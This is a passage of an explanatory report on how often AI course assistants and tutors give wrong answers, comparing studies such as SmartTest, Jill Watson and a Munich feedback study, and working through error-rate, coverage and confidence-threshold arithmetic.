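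Overall, 46% of the conversations about problem scenarios contained an error, compared with 16% of those with short-answer questions. A scenario asks the student to find the elements of an offence and argue whether the facts support each of them, so the model can misjudge many half-right answers. In round 5, the right answers were only a few words long. The type of question probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because Alimardani and Jane also kept improving their instructions and, from round 3, reduced the randomness of the model's output.

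The 6.3% is also imprecise. It comes from only 32 conversations, so its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 20%. Both errors in that round were the same. The right answer was "specific deterrence" and "rehabilitation", and SmartTest accepted plain "deterrence" from two students who had already given "rehabilitation". When other students wrote "deterrence" first, or gave both words together, it told them to try again or corrected them. Alimardani and Jane had tried many possible replies before the class but had not thought of this order, and any test with questions prepared in advance can miss cases in this way.

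Invented facts were rarer than Alimardani and Jane had expected. They think this is because SmartTest's instructions contained all the necessary content, so it did not have to recall any law. It had more trouble following the instructions and judging what the student had written. An audit of invented facts alone would therefore have made SmartTest look much better than it was.

Alimardani and Jane later replayed five of the bad conversations up to the point where SmartTest had gone wrong, and had newer models write the next reply. They ran each model three times and marked the replies out of 5. The six newer models' average scores ranged from 0.7 points below the original GPT-4's to 2.0 points above it. All six date from 2024 or early 2025, so their ranking is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. One model's three replies to the same conversation differed by as much as 3.5 points, so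 a teacher can learn little from trying a question once and getting a good reply.

### The statistics exam in Munich

Herklotz and colleagues studied GPT-4's written feedback on a mock exam at the University of Munich. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course took the exam, which had 38 tasks, on an online platform. GPT-4 wrote 2,389 comments on their answers. For each one, it received the question, the student's answer, the scoring rules and the teachers' correct solution. One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all the comments and flagged anything that might mislead or confuse a first-term student. A colleague then checked only the flagged comments, so the count would have left out any errors the first reader missed.

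They found errors in 167 comments, or 7.0%, although the model was given the correct solution every time. Of these comments, 137 were on wrong answers and 30 were on right ones. The feedback was therefore least reliable for the students who most needed it. Since the exam had slightly more wrong answers than right ones, the error rate was about 11% for comments on wrong answers and 2.6% for comments on right ones.

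Two tasks produced 64 of the 167 errors. One asked for quartiles from a table the exam had just introduced, and in 34 comments the model used an earlier table. The other involved a variable that recorded only whether a household had children. In 30 comments the model treated it as the number of children. These are faithfulness errors, since the right information was in the model's input.

Other errors are harder to classify. Ten students wrote that a household spends 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income. The model's feedback called this wrong and gave the answer as 30 cents, apparently because the teachers' solution used that figure. In 14 comments on the chi-squared statistic, which measures whether two variables are related, the model printed one valid formula but explained a different valid one, and the mismatch would confuse a beginner.

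Herklotz and colleagues found fewer than five hallucinations that were outright inventions, which is less than 0.2% of the comments. In one comment, birds and fish turned up in a table about dogs and cats. The error rate for the same set of comments is therefore 7.0% if the count includes everything misleading, or below 0.2% if it includes only inventions.

### From messages to conversations

The unit of counting makes as much difference as the definition. If each message has a chance e of containing an error, and errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error in n messages is

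P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

LearnLM made 5 errors in 3,617 messages, so e is 0.14%. At that rate, a student who reads 20 messages has a 2.7% chance of meeting an error. At e = 2%, the chance is 33%. Over 200 messages, which a keen student might read in a semester, the chance rises to 24% at LearnLM's rate and 98% at 2%. *From Passive Watching to Active Learning* (Bodonhelyi, Thaqi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 97.6% of responses from SAM, a chatbot that answers questions about lecture videos, were accurate, which puts its error rate slightly above 2%.

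A class of 120 students who read 20 messages each can expect about 3 errors at LearnLM's rate and 48 at a rate of 2%. A teacher could look into 3 errors and correct them in the next lecture, but doing the same for 48 would be harder.

The same formula, turned around, converts a rate per conversation into a rate per message:

e = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

SmartTest's 46% on problem scenarios comes to about 12% per message if a conversation contains five replies, 5.9% if it contains ten, and about 3% if it contains twenty. So the 7.0% from Munich may well be no better than SmartTest's result. Both studies used the same version of GPT-4.

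Students in Munich received an average of 34 comments each, of which 2.4 contained an error. If the errors had been independent, 92% of the students would have received at least one comment with an error.

Errors are not really independent. They may be concentrated in certain conversations, such as those where a student writes unclearly. Suppose e averages 2%, but all the errors occur in a tenth of the conversations, where 20% of messages are wrong. Over 20 messages, only about 10% of students then see an error, compared with 33% under the simple formula, but those students see four errors each on average.

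### One right answer and sixteen

Errors can also be concentrated in certain questions. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 136 sets of four closely related tasks that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. They ran each of 18 models six times on every task. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

From the six tries, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would get a whole family right on four tries at each of the four tasks, sixteen answers in all. For one task with c right answers out of six, the chance that four tries drawn at random are all right is

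C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. Five right answers out of six give 5 ÷ 15, so one slip cuts the score for that task to a third. Multiplying the four tasks' scores gives the score for the family. On this stricter measure the five best models averaged 86%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%.

Small differences between models on a single try become large over sixteen tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on whole families.

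Even so, 86% is higher than it would be if errors were independent. The five best models were right 96.9% of the time on average, and 0.969¹⁶ is only 60%. They did better because many of their errors fell on the same few tasks. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest from tasks that it got right on only some tries.

A course assistant with this pattern would answer most questions reliably but get a few wrong for nearly everyone who asked. The quartile task in Munich came close to this, with the same error appearing in about half of the students' feedback. Such errors are bad for the class but comparatively easy to find, since a teacher can ask the assistant the most common questions in advance.

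Such a test needs more than one wording per question. Among the 12 best models, failures within a family were usually confined to one of its four tasks, even though all four required the same skill.

The figures do not apply to a course. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that some model had already failed, and none of the tasks involved course documents. Misreading pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers, and the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only task families. People are not perfectly consistent either, since individuals working without tools got 90.8% of the original tasks right on one attempt.

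However, two kinds of failure in the test would matter in a course, where teachers often change details in textbook exercises. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model overlooked the detail that made the question different and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

The other kind occurred mostly in the smallest and fastest models, which accounted for 111 of 132 failures in simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132, the response reached the right result step by step but then gave a different final answer. These models also did worst overall. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite fell from 68.7% on a single try to 18.6% on whole families. This is evidence against the idea that smaller models make fewer errors, though none of these models had course material to keep to. The direct comparisons are in "Whether a smaller model makes fewer errors".

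### Why published error rates do not compare

The studies of feedback and course assistants report error rates from 0.14% to more than 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted as an error.

| Study | What counts as an error | Counted per | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* | Factual error | Drafted message | 0.14% |
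| Bodonhelyi and colleagues | Inaccurate response | Response | 2.4% |
| Herklotz and colleagues | Anything misleading or confusing to a beginner | Comment | 7.0% |
| Jia and colleagues, GPT-4 | Contradiction of the source, or no support in it | Sentence | 23.5% |
| Alimardani and Jane, short answers | Wrong, confusing or uncorrected | Conversation | 6% to 27% |
| Alimardani and Jane, scenarios | Wrong, confusing or uncorrected | Conversation | 40% to 54% |

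Jia and colleagues also tested BART, an older and much smaller model that they had trained on teachers' feedback. It hallucinated in 27.1% of its sentences, slightly more than GPT-4. BART contradicted the student's report more often (16.0% against 9.8%), while GPT-4 more often added something that the report did not support (13.7% against 11.1%). Which model looks better therefore depends on whether a researcher counts contradictions, unsupported additions or both.

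GPT-4 also tended to begin by summarising the student's report. These summary sentences were accurate but told the student nothing new, and they lowered GPT-4's hallucination rate per sentence. A model can therefore improve its score by adding such sentences.

Even careful researchers use "error rate" for different units. In the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*, Alimardani and Jane use it for the share of SmartTest's conversations that had at least one error. A reader could take an error rate of 27% to mean that more than a quarter of its replies were wrong.

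The error rate also depends on how unanswered questions are counted. In the hypothetical 100 questions from the first section, the large model gets 90 right and 8 wrong, the small one gets 60 right and 2 wrong, and each declines the rest. The large model gets 8% of all the questions wrong and the small one 2%, a factor of 4. If only answered questions count, the rates are 8.2% and 3.2%, a factor of 2.5. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge covered in "Whether a smaller model makes fewer errors", divides the wrong answers by all the questions the model did not get right. The rates are then 80% (8 of 10) for the large model and 5% (2 of 40) for the small one, a factor of 16.

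## Answering only when confident

An assistant that can decline questions should be judged on both its error rate and its coverage. The error rate is the share of answered questions that it gets wrong, and coverage is the share of all questions that it answers, rightly or wrongly. In the hypothetical 100 questions, the large model had an error rate of 8.2% and a coverage of 98%, while the small model had an error rate of 3.2% and a coverage of 62%. A model can lower its error rate by abstaining more often, without knowing anything more, so the small model's lower error rate may come from abstaining 38 times when the large model abstained only twice.

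Suppose the teacher has the large model decline the 36 questions on which it is least confident, which lowers its coverage to 62%, the same as the small model's. If those 36 include 7 of its 8 errors, it gives 61 right answers and 1 wrong one, slightly better than the small model's 60 and 2. If its confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are correct, it gives about 57 right answers and 5 wrong ones. At equal coverage, the safer model may be the one whose confidence better predicts which of its answers are wrong.

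### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the chance that an answer is right. As before, a right answer counts as 1, silence as 0 and a wrong answer as −L. Answering is then worth, on average,

p − (1 − p)L.

This is more than 0, the value of silence, when

p > L ÷ (1 + L).

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, L is 1 and the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If the harm is five times the good, the assistant needs to be 83% sure. Conversely, someone who sets the threshold at t is assuming that a wrong answer does t ÷ (1 − t) times as much harm as a right one does good.

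The table applies this to another 100 hypothetical questions. The assistant is 99% sure of its answer to 40 of them, 90% sure on 30, 70% sure on 20 and 40% sure on 10. In each group, the percentage of correct answers equals the assistant's confidence.

| Questions it answers | Right | Wrong | Error rate | Worth if L = 1 | Worth if L = 5 | Worth if L = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 surest | 39.6 | 0.4 | 1.0% | 39 | 38 | 27 |
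| The 70 surest | 66.6 | 3.4 | 4.9% | 63 | 50 | −42 |
| The 90 surest | 80.6 | 9.4 | 10.4% | 71 | 34 | −220 |
| All 100 | 84.6 | 15.4 | 15.4% | 69 | 8 | −408 |

The best policy is to answer 90 questions if L is 1, 70 if L is 5 and 40 if L is 32. The model is the same in every row, so readers can learn little about a model from a published error rate unless the coverage is also given.

### The 97% rule

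Ashok Goel teaches an online master's course on artificial intelligence at Georgia Tech. In 2016, about 300 students posted roughly 10,000 messages a term on the course forum, more than Goel and eight teaching assistants could handle. Many questions came up every term, such as where to find an assignment or how long it should be. That January, Goel's group added a ninth assistant, Jill Watson, built with IBM's Watson software. The students did not learn that it was a program until late April, so they had no special reason to doubt its answers.

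*Jill Watson: A Virtual Teaching Assistant for Online Education* (Goel and Polepeddi, 2018) describes a program that stored questions from earlier terms, sorted into categories, with the answers that staff had given. The program assigned each new question to a category and returned the stored answer if it was more than 97% confident of the category. It checked the forum every 15 minutes from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m. and skipped any question that a person had already answered.

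At first the program was often wrong. According to Georgia Tech's *Artificial Intelligence Course Creates AI Teaching Assistant* (2016), when a student wanted to organise a meet-up to go over the video lessons, the program suggested a textbook to supplement them. It had matched keywords without addressing the request. The program posted these early answers to a hidden forum, where students could not see them. For some weeks staff checked each answer before passing it on, and by the end of March the program was posting by itself.

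A threshold of 97% implies an L of 0.97 ÷ 0.03, or about 32. On that reckoning, one wrong answer cancels the good of 32 right ones. That seems extreme for a question about the length of an assignment, but the calculation assumes that silence is worth nothing. In Goel's course, a question that Jill Watson skipped stayed on the forum until a person answered it. If that later answer is worth v, the program should reply only when

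p > (L + v) ÷ (1 + L).

A reply that comes some hours late is still worth most of a prompt one, so v can be set at 0.8, and the 97% threshold then implies an L of less than 6. A strict threshold therefore makes good sense when teaching staff answer the questions that the assistant doesn't. It is harder to justify when students use the assistant at midnight before a deadline and have nobody else to ask.

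The program left most of the work to people. Goel and Polepeddi found that the first version answered only a small percentage of questions, but its answers were almost always correct or nearly correct. A redeployment that autumn answered a larger share and was right more often, probably because it had more old questions to draw on. Georgia Tech had set a goal of answering 40% of all questions by the end of that year. In spring 2017, a third version, which matched questions by the concepts in them, answered 34% of the questions about the three class assignments, and 91% of its answers were correct. For every 100 such questions, it gave about 31 right answers and 3 wrong ones, and left 66 for the staff.

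### Confidence has to match accuracy

The formula uses the true chance of being right, but a program can only estimate that chance. A program is well calibrated if its estimates match the true chances, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Suppose a program reports 97% confidence but is right only 90% of the time. At an L of 32, each answer is worth 0.90 − 0.10 × 32 = −2.3 on average, so students would be better off if the program didn't answer.

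The 97% figure reported for the first Jill Watson measured the program's confidence in the question's category, although Georgia Tech told the public that the program posted when it was 97% sure that its answer was correct. A program can categorize a question correctly and still return last term's word limit, or a general rule when the student asked about an exception.

The third version's 91% accuracy is also too low for a well calibrated program with a 97% threshold. Each answer such a program posted would have at least a 97% chance of being right, so its overall accuracy would be above 97%. Whatever threshold the third version used, its answers were better than silence only if L was below about 10 (0.91 ÷ 0.09).

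Students who asked unusual questions, or worded them unusually, were also less likely to get an answer. Tate (2018), in *Jill Watson's Terrific Twos*, quotes Marissa Gonzales, a member of the evaluation team, who found that a small change of wording could leave the program unable to respond. According to Goel, in *The Return of Jill Watson*, the program was also biased because its stored questions reflected who had taken the course before. ChatGMP's users had similar trouble with wording, but Jill Watson's threshold could at least block a poor match.

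### Why language models guess

A sorting program produces a confidence figure as part of its work. With a chatbot, the simplest method is to tell it to answer only if it knows. Kalai and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters. They asked it three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Their 2025 explanation starts with the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". With no penalty for errors, L is 0 and so is the threshold. Even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday then has a better expected score than abstaining. Students have the same incentive in exams, where a guess may earn a mark that a blank answer would not.

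Suppose two models both know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 5 right. The usual scoring gives the first model 70 points and the second 75, so developers who tune their models to do well on the usual tests will tend to produce models that guess. If each wrong answer loses one point (L = 1), the first model still scores 70, but the second scores 75 − 25 = 50.

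Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but "I don't know" might still score lower on its scale than a fair answer that contains hallucinations. They conclude that adding a few tests for hallucination will not help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

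"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold in the question itself. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a mistake loses 9 points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The penalty for a threshold t is t ÷ (1 − t). (For a threshold of 75% it should be 3, though the paper prints 2.) A tester could then change the threshold and check whether the model's errors and abstentions change as they should. Some school and university entrance exams have long penalized mistakes this way, including older versions of the American SAT.

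The mathematics shows that the usual scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of the guessing in actual models comes from that reward. Other parts of training may also encourage it. The section "Whether a smaller model makes fewer errors" covers how often current models guess. Instructing a course assistant to abstain works against a habit that the model may have learned in training, so the makers have good reason to check its answers as well.

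### Jill Watson on ChatGPT

Goel's group rebuilt Jill Watson several times. A 2019 version used BERT, a Google language model, to answer from documents such as user guides. The version used in the artificial intelligence course from autumn 2021 to autumn 2022 covered only the syllabus. It sorted each question by intent and filled in a ready-made reply, according to Maiti and Goel (2024) in *How Do Students Interact with an LLM-powered Virtual Teaching Assistant*. The next version, from 2023, used ChatGPT and could also answer from the textbook.

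Taneja and colleagues describe the ChatGPT version in detail. Suppose a student who has been asking about Assignment 2 types "When is it due?"

1. ChatGPT rewrites the question so that it makes sense alone: "When is Assignment 2 due?" The search step needs this, because "it" matches nothing in the syllabus. The prompt contains three worked examples.
2. ChatGPT sorts the question. Greetings get a polite reply, and questions about Jill Watson get an answer from a short description of the system. A question that fits nowhere gets a fixed message that asks the student to rephrase. Questions about the course go on to the search.
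3. The search compares the question, together with the student's earlier questions, with every stored passage. It holds each passage both as cleaned-up text and as a summary, and uses whichever matches better. A syllabus may mention an exam on one line and its date on another, and the summary brings them together. The search keeps the 20 closest passages.
4. ChatGPT receives the first five passages, the conversation so far and today's date, and either writes an answer with a citation or refuses.
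5. A further prompt checks whether the reply is a refusal. If it is, the program returns to step 4 with the next five passages. After four refusals the student is told that the answer is not available.
6. If there is an answer, ChatGPT judges whether the five passages imply it. If they do, the student gets the answer as it is. If they do not, the program puts a warning in front that its confidence is low and that the student should check.

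A separate filter also screens questions and answers for offensive or dangerous text.

This design has no counterpart to the 97%. The program makes a series of yes-or-no judgements, so a teacher cannot set it to be stricter about deadlines than about definitions. Step 6 also doesn't make the program abstain, so the student still reads the doubtful answer, and the warning helps only if the student then checks the syllabus.

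The final check has the usual limits of a faithfulness test, and a further weakness is that it uses ChatGPT to judge ChatGPT's own answers. Taneja and colleagues chose the prompt that caught the largest share of unsupported answers. A check this strict tends to put warnings on some sound answers too, and students may learn to ignore warnings that appear too often.

The first class to use this version, in autumn 2023, had neither the warning nor the citations. When one student asked about the RPM project, Jill Watson answered that RPM meant "Resource Planning and Management". It stands for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a kind of puzzle used in intelligence tests. The student objected, and Jill Watson then gave the right name. The check in step 6 should catch this sort of invention, provided the passages don't contain the invented phrase.

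Taneja and colleagues acknowledge that, with so many steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If five steps each worked 95% of the time and any failure ruined the answer, only about 77% of the answers would be right. The sorting in step 2 can also turn away a legitimate question that looks irrelevant, whether or not the model could have answered it correctly.

### The test with 150 questions

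Taneja and colleagues compared an older Jill Watson without ChatGPT, the new version, and OpenAI's Assistants service, which also let a teacher upload documents for a chatbot to search. Four students wrote 150 questions from the syllabus, e-book and video transcripts of the artificial intelligence course. They deliberately included some that the documents could not answer, and for these "I don't know" counted as a pass. Human graders marked the responses, with a kappa of 0.76, and then reviewed the failures to identify their causes.

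| System | Passes | Failures | Harmful answers | Confusing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older Jill Watson | 39 (26.0%) | 111 | Not reported | About 67 |
| OpenAI Assistants | 47 (31.3%) | 103 | About 17 | About 75 |
| Jill Watson with ChatGPT | 115 (76.7%) | 35 | About 2 | About 22 |

An answer counted as harmful if it could mislead a student in a way that harmed them. The original results give harmful and confusing answers as percentages of failures, so the counts in the table are conversions. Harmful answers made up 16.5% of failures for the Assistants service and 5.7% for the new Jill Watson, a ratio of about 3 to 1. But the ratio is more than 8 to 1 when comparing the number of harmful answers, because the new Jill Watson also failed far less often.

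Both of the ChatGPT-based systems ran on the same version of GPT-3.5. The differences between 47 passes and 115, and between 17 harmful answers and 2, must therefore come from how each system prepared the documents, searched them and instructed the model to refuse. For a teacher choosing between a small and a large model, the choice of model may not be the most important one. The comparison is limited, though, because the makers of Jill Watson ran the test themselves and could only guess at how the Assistants service worked inside. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so the percentages don't show what either approach would achieve now.

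The older system is the nearest thing in the test to a correct-only assistant. Its replies came from templates and a table of course information. Suppose that none of its answers did harm, which is the most favourable assumption. Counting each pass as 1 and each harmful answer as −L, the older system scores 39 and the new one 115 − 2L, so the older one is better only if

L > (115 − 39) ÷ 2 = 38.

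This is above even the 32 implied by the 97% rule of 2016. The Assistants service scores 47 − 17L, which falls below the older system when L exceeds about 0.5. Good retrieval and refusals made a language model worth using, which it hardly was otherwise.

The figure of 38 is uncertain because it depends on only two harmful answers. The true rate could be between about 0.2% and 4.7% of questions. At 4.7%, or 7 harmful answers in 150, the older system would be better once L reaches about 11. Goel's own summary gives slightly different results for the new system, with 78.7% passes and apparently one harmful answer, which would raise the figure from 38 to about 79.

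The calculation also treats every other failure as harmless, which favors the older system. Taneja and colleagues count an answer as confusing if it is mostly irrelevant or indisputably wrong. The older system gave about 67 such answers and the newer one 22, so templates and stored facts did not make the older system's answers reliably correct. If each confusing answer harms a student as much as a right answer helps, the older system is better only when L is above roughly 60.

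### Deadlines and textbooks

Before using Jill Watson in a class, Goel's group also tests it on questions generated from the course documents by another language model, Google's PaLM. Goel reports accuracies of 75% to 97% depending on the source, typically above 90% for answers from textbooks but only about 75% to 80% for answers from syllabi. Georgia Tech repeated the 75% to 97% range in a 2025 article headlined "Jill Watson Outperforms ChatGPT in Real Classrooms", although the figures come from test questions, not from a classroom. The team now works under a start-up, which gives it an interest in good results.

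Accuracy is lower on syllabi than on textbooks, which is a problem for a course assistant because syllabi contain the deadlines, where an error can harm a student most. If every miss was a wrong answer and not a refusal, answering syllabus questions is better than not answering only when L is below 3 at 75% accuracy, or below 4 at 80%. For textbook questions, at 90% accuracy, the limit is 9. A single threshold for all questions is therefore a poor fit. A teacher could reasonably require near certainty for dates, or have the assistant take them from a table that staff keep up to date, and accept more risk for explanations, which students can check against the book.

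Restricting an assistant to the syllabus, however, also changes what students ask. Maiti and Goel found that students asked the syllabus-only version about 85 questions a semester on average, while the newer ChatGPT version received 2,173 in a course of about 200 students. They attribute the increase to the newer version's greater abilities and to students' growing familiarity with AI. The newer version also held a private conversation with each student, and every follow-up counted as a question. Students soon stop asking what an assistant cannot answer, and coverage, measured as a share of the questions asked, leaves out those unasked questions.

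More questions also mean more errors. If 1.3% of answers were harmful, as in the test, 2,173 questions would produce about 29 harmful answers a semester. They would also produce nearly 1,700 good ones, compared with about 22 from the older system at its own question volume and pass rate. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because real questions differ from test questions. Jill Watson was still in use in the online master's programme in spring 2026, according to the *AI ALOE Newsletter Spring 26* (2026) from AI-ALOE, the research institute behind the assistant. The section "What students learn with fixed answers and with generative assistants" covers its effect on grades.

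### The demand for zero errors

As L grows, the threshold L ÷ (1 + L) approaches 1, so an assistant that is never completely certain eventually answers nothing. The economist Joshua Gans makes the same point with the example of a chatbot that answers only questions about the colour of the sky, always with "blue". It will not hallucinate, but nobody would want it. Gans argues that refusing the more worrying questions reduces false answers, but every refusal makes the chatbot less useful, so the best rate of hallucination is above zero.

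Gans has a stake in this argument because he helped design All Day TA, a commercial course assistant, and sellers of such assistants benefit if customers accept some errors. All Day TA relies heavily on the professor's material and refuses questions that seem unrelated to the course. Its website once promised "no hallucinations", which Gans admits was his mistake. The argument still holds for any assistant whose answers carry some risk, but it does not settle how many errors are acceptable. A professor who sets L at 30 can agree with every step and still want an assistant that refuses most questions.

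Some professors have told Gans that they would prefer an imperfect assistant because it keeps students alert. He replies by asking why they don't choose a textbook with known errors. But he grants that people pay less attention to a system as it becomes more reliable, as with self-driving cars. This complicates the formula, which treats L as fixed. If students stop checking an assistant that is nearly always right, each error it makes does more damage than the same error from an assistant they distrust.

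According to Gans, most of All Day TA's mistakes came from errors or unclear passages in the materials professors had uploaded. A higher confidence threshold would prevent few of these mistakes, because the assistant can assign high confidence to a wrong date in the syllabus. All Day TA instead lets professors correct its mistakes, so a wrong date found in the first week need not mislead students after that.

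## Whether a smaller model makes fewer errors

Premise 3 is that a smaller model gives fewer wrong answers. Its supporters tend to compare a small model that works from course documents with a public chatbot that answers from everything it learned in training. The two differ in size and in whether they must keep to the course material, and a teacher can combine these choices in four ways.

| | Answers only from course material | Answers from anything it has learned |
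|---|---|---|
| Small model | The first ChatGMP, where FLAN-T5 base rewords a teacher's stored reply | An open model with 8 billion parameters and no course documents |
| Large model | Jill Watson on ChatGPT, which may use only the passages it receives | ChatGPT as any student can use it |

A fair test of premise 3 would vary the model's size and keep the course material the same. Researchers working in real courses have mostly kept the same model and varied the material instead. Some also tested a setting between the columns of the table, in which the model receives the material but may still use its own knowledge. Giving the model the material has a different effect from restricting the model to it.

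### Where the errors come from

*Evaluating the Impact of Advanced LLM Techniques on AI-Lecture Tutors* (Kahl, Löffler et al., 2024) describes two sources of knowledge in a language model, the parameters learned in training and the prompt. When the prompt contains a stored answer, the words of that answer become much more probable in the output. A small model's parameters hold few other facts about the subject and few other ways to phrase the answer, so the most likely next word is usually the next word of the stored answer. This is probably why FLAN-T5 base copied its stored answers almost word for word. A large model's parameters hold more about the subject, so it rewords the answer and adds to it, and any addition may be wrong.

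Without the stored answer, a small model is at a disadvantage because it has less room for rare facts than a large one. It can still write a fluent sentence about tank cleaning, but the content is less likely to be right. It also may not decline to answer. Kahl and colleagues, who were building a tutor for a robotics course in Münster, found that a standard model tended to produce some answer even when it lacked the facts or had not understood the question.

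A simple formula keeps these effects apart. Let s be the share of questions for which the search finds a passage with the answer, and m the chance that the model misreads that passage. For the remaining questions, let u be the chance that the model doesn't know the answer itself, and g the chance that it then guesses. If guesses are nearly always wrong, the share of wrong answers is

w = s × m + (1 − s) × u × g.

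A larger model should misread less (lower m) and know more (lower u). Telling a model to use only the course material is meant to lower g.

Suppose the search succeeds for 90% of questions. A hypothetical small model misreads 4% of the passages found. When the search fails, it lacks the answer to 90% of questions and guesses at a fifth of those, so 5.4% of its answers are wrong overall. A hypothetical large model misreads 1% of passages, lacks the answer to 40% of questions when the search fails and guesses at three-fifths of those, so 3.3% of its answers are wrong. If the search succeeds for only half the questions, the small model has the lower error rate, 11.0% against 12.5%, because it guesses less often. If the teacher can get the large model to guess as rarely as the small one, the large model's error rate in this second case falls to 4.5%.

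So premise 3 is true only if small models guess so much less often than large ones that they make up for knowing less and reading worse.

### Eight small models in Copenhagen

The study by Katharakis and colleagues is the most encouraging for anyone who wants to use a small model. They used eight open models, which anyone can download and run, to build assistants for a graduate course in mathematics and statistics, and compared them with GPT-4o. The sources included 726 lecture slides. The average hallucination rate was 37.19% without retrieval and 0% with it.

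The paper does not define the hallucination rate, explain how it was counted, or give it for each model. The average covers "all models", so readers cannot tell whether the small ones hallucinated more or less than GPT-4o, which is the comparison premise 3 depends on. The drop from 37% to 0% is evidence that retrieval reduces hallucinations.

The zero is also less precise than it looks. The test had 50 questions, 21 on theory and 29 from assignments. The researchers put each question to eight models ten times and graded the 4,000 responses themselves. When n independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. That limit would be below 0.1% if all 4,000 responses were independent, but ten attempts at the same question are far from independent. If only the 50 different questions count, the limit is 6%.

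The quality scores from the same test show that a model with a hallucination rate of zero can still give unsuccessful answers. The table gives the average number of successful answers. Each total is the sum of the two columns. GPT-4o's theory score is approximate because the study reports only that the three best small models matched it.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Theory, of 21 | Assignments, of 29 | Total, of 50 |
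|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 200 | About 20.6 | 27.1 | About 47.7 |
| Granite 3.3 | 8 | 14.1 | 26.2 | 40.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 8 | 16.3 | 22.9 | 39.2 |
| Phi-4 | 14 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 10.0 | 27.9 | 37.9 |
| Qwen 3 | 14 | 16.1 | 10.0 | 26.1 |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 17 | 20.6 | 3.2 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7 | 20.6 | 2.9 | 23.5 |
| Mistral | 7 | 15.0 | 8.2 | 23.2 |

A theory answer succeeded if it was accurate, thorough and not misleading. Gemma 3 succeeded on 10 of the 21 questions. Its other 11 answers were therefore inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, but none of them counted as a hallucination.

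On the assignments, the assistant had to guide the student without solving the problem, so even a correct full solution counted as a failure. LLaMA 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 probably failed mostly by giving full solutions. In an earlier trial, the researchers asked each model six times for help with a matrix problem. DeepSeek-R1 gave guidance instead of the solution only once, and LLaMA 4 Scout never did.

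Katharakis and colleagues conclude that small models can match large ones, but no single small model did so on both theory questions and assignments. Phi-4, LLaMA 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 matched GPT-4o on theory, and Gemma 3 slightly beat it on assignments. Granite 3.3, the best small model overall, had about 7 fewer successes in 50 than GPT-4o. A teacher could send theory questions to one small model and assignments to another, but would need a reliable way to sort the questions.

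Among the small models themselves, size predicted very little. Two models with 14 billion parameters scored 39.0 and 26.1, and the two with 8 billion beat the one with 17 billion. (LLaMA 4 Scout is also a doubtful member of the group. It computes with 17 billion parameters at a time but stores 109 billion.)

Another early trial gives some evidence about m, the chance of misreading a passage. The researchers asked who the course instructor was, which the slides stated. GPT-4o and five of the small models answered correctly on all six attempts. Granite 3.3 was right four times, Gemma 3 twice and LLaMA 3.1 never, so the small models were right 36 times out of 48 in total. All nine assistants searched the same slides with the same encoder, so the differences most likely came from what each model did with the passages. The trial covered only one question in an unfinished system, but a correct-only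 assistant should do best on questions of this kind.

None of this says much about FLAN-T5 base. The models that Katharakis and colleagues call small have 28 to 68 times as many parameters.

### The same model with and without course material

In the comparison with Jill Watson, two assistants built on the same GPT-3.5 model differed greatly in how many harmful answers they gave. Researchers at Michigan and Stanford have since found similar effects with newer models and real students' questions.

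*Specialist vs. Generalist Generative AI for Student Learning* (O'Dell and DeOrio, 2025) compared three chatbots on 340 questions that students had posted on the forum of a web programming course at the University of Michigan. Instructors put each question to all three. The first was ChatGPT. The second could search the material for all five course projects, including lectures, tutorials and about 2,500 old forum threads with staff answers. The third had material for only the project the question was about. All three used GPT-4, so model size cannot explain the differences between them.

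| Chatbot | Correct | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| With material for the whole course | 80% | 70% |
| With material for one project | 77% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 70% | 26% |

The course-wide chatbot gave wrong answers 20% of the time, compared with 30% for ChatGPT. Limiting the material to one project did not improve accuracy further. The 3-point difference between the two course chatbots could easily be due to chance, so a teacher does not need to build a separate assistant for every assignment.

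The difference in helpfulness is much larger. At least 44% of ChatGPT's answers were correct but unhelpful. One student asked whether the timestamps on a web page had to update in real time. The course chatbots replied that they did not. ChatGPT gave a reasonable explanation of each option's advantages, but the student still didn't know what the project required.

The 70% probably overstates how often ChatGPT was correct. The instructors judged correctness from the question alone, without considering what the project required, and some long answers passed only because they listed many possibilities, one of which was right. However, the instructors knew which chatbot had written each answer, which could have biased them towards the chatbots built for their course.

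Accuracy depended more on the subject of the question than on which chatbot answered it. The course-wide chatbot was correct on 96% of questions about the first project, which began with two simple web pages, and on 65% of questions about the last one, a search engine. A teacher who tests an assistant only on the opening weeks of a course may greatly overestimate its accuracy.

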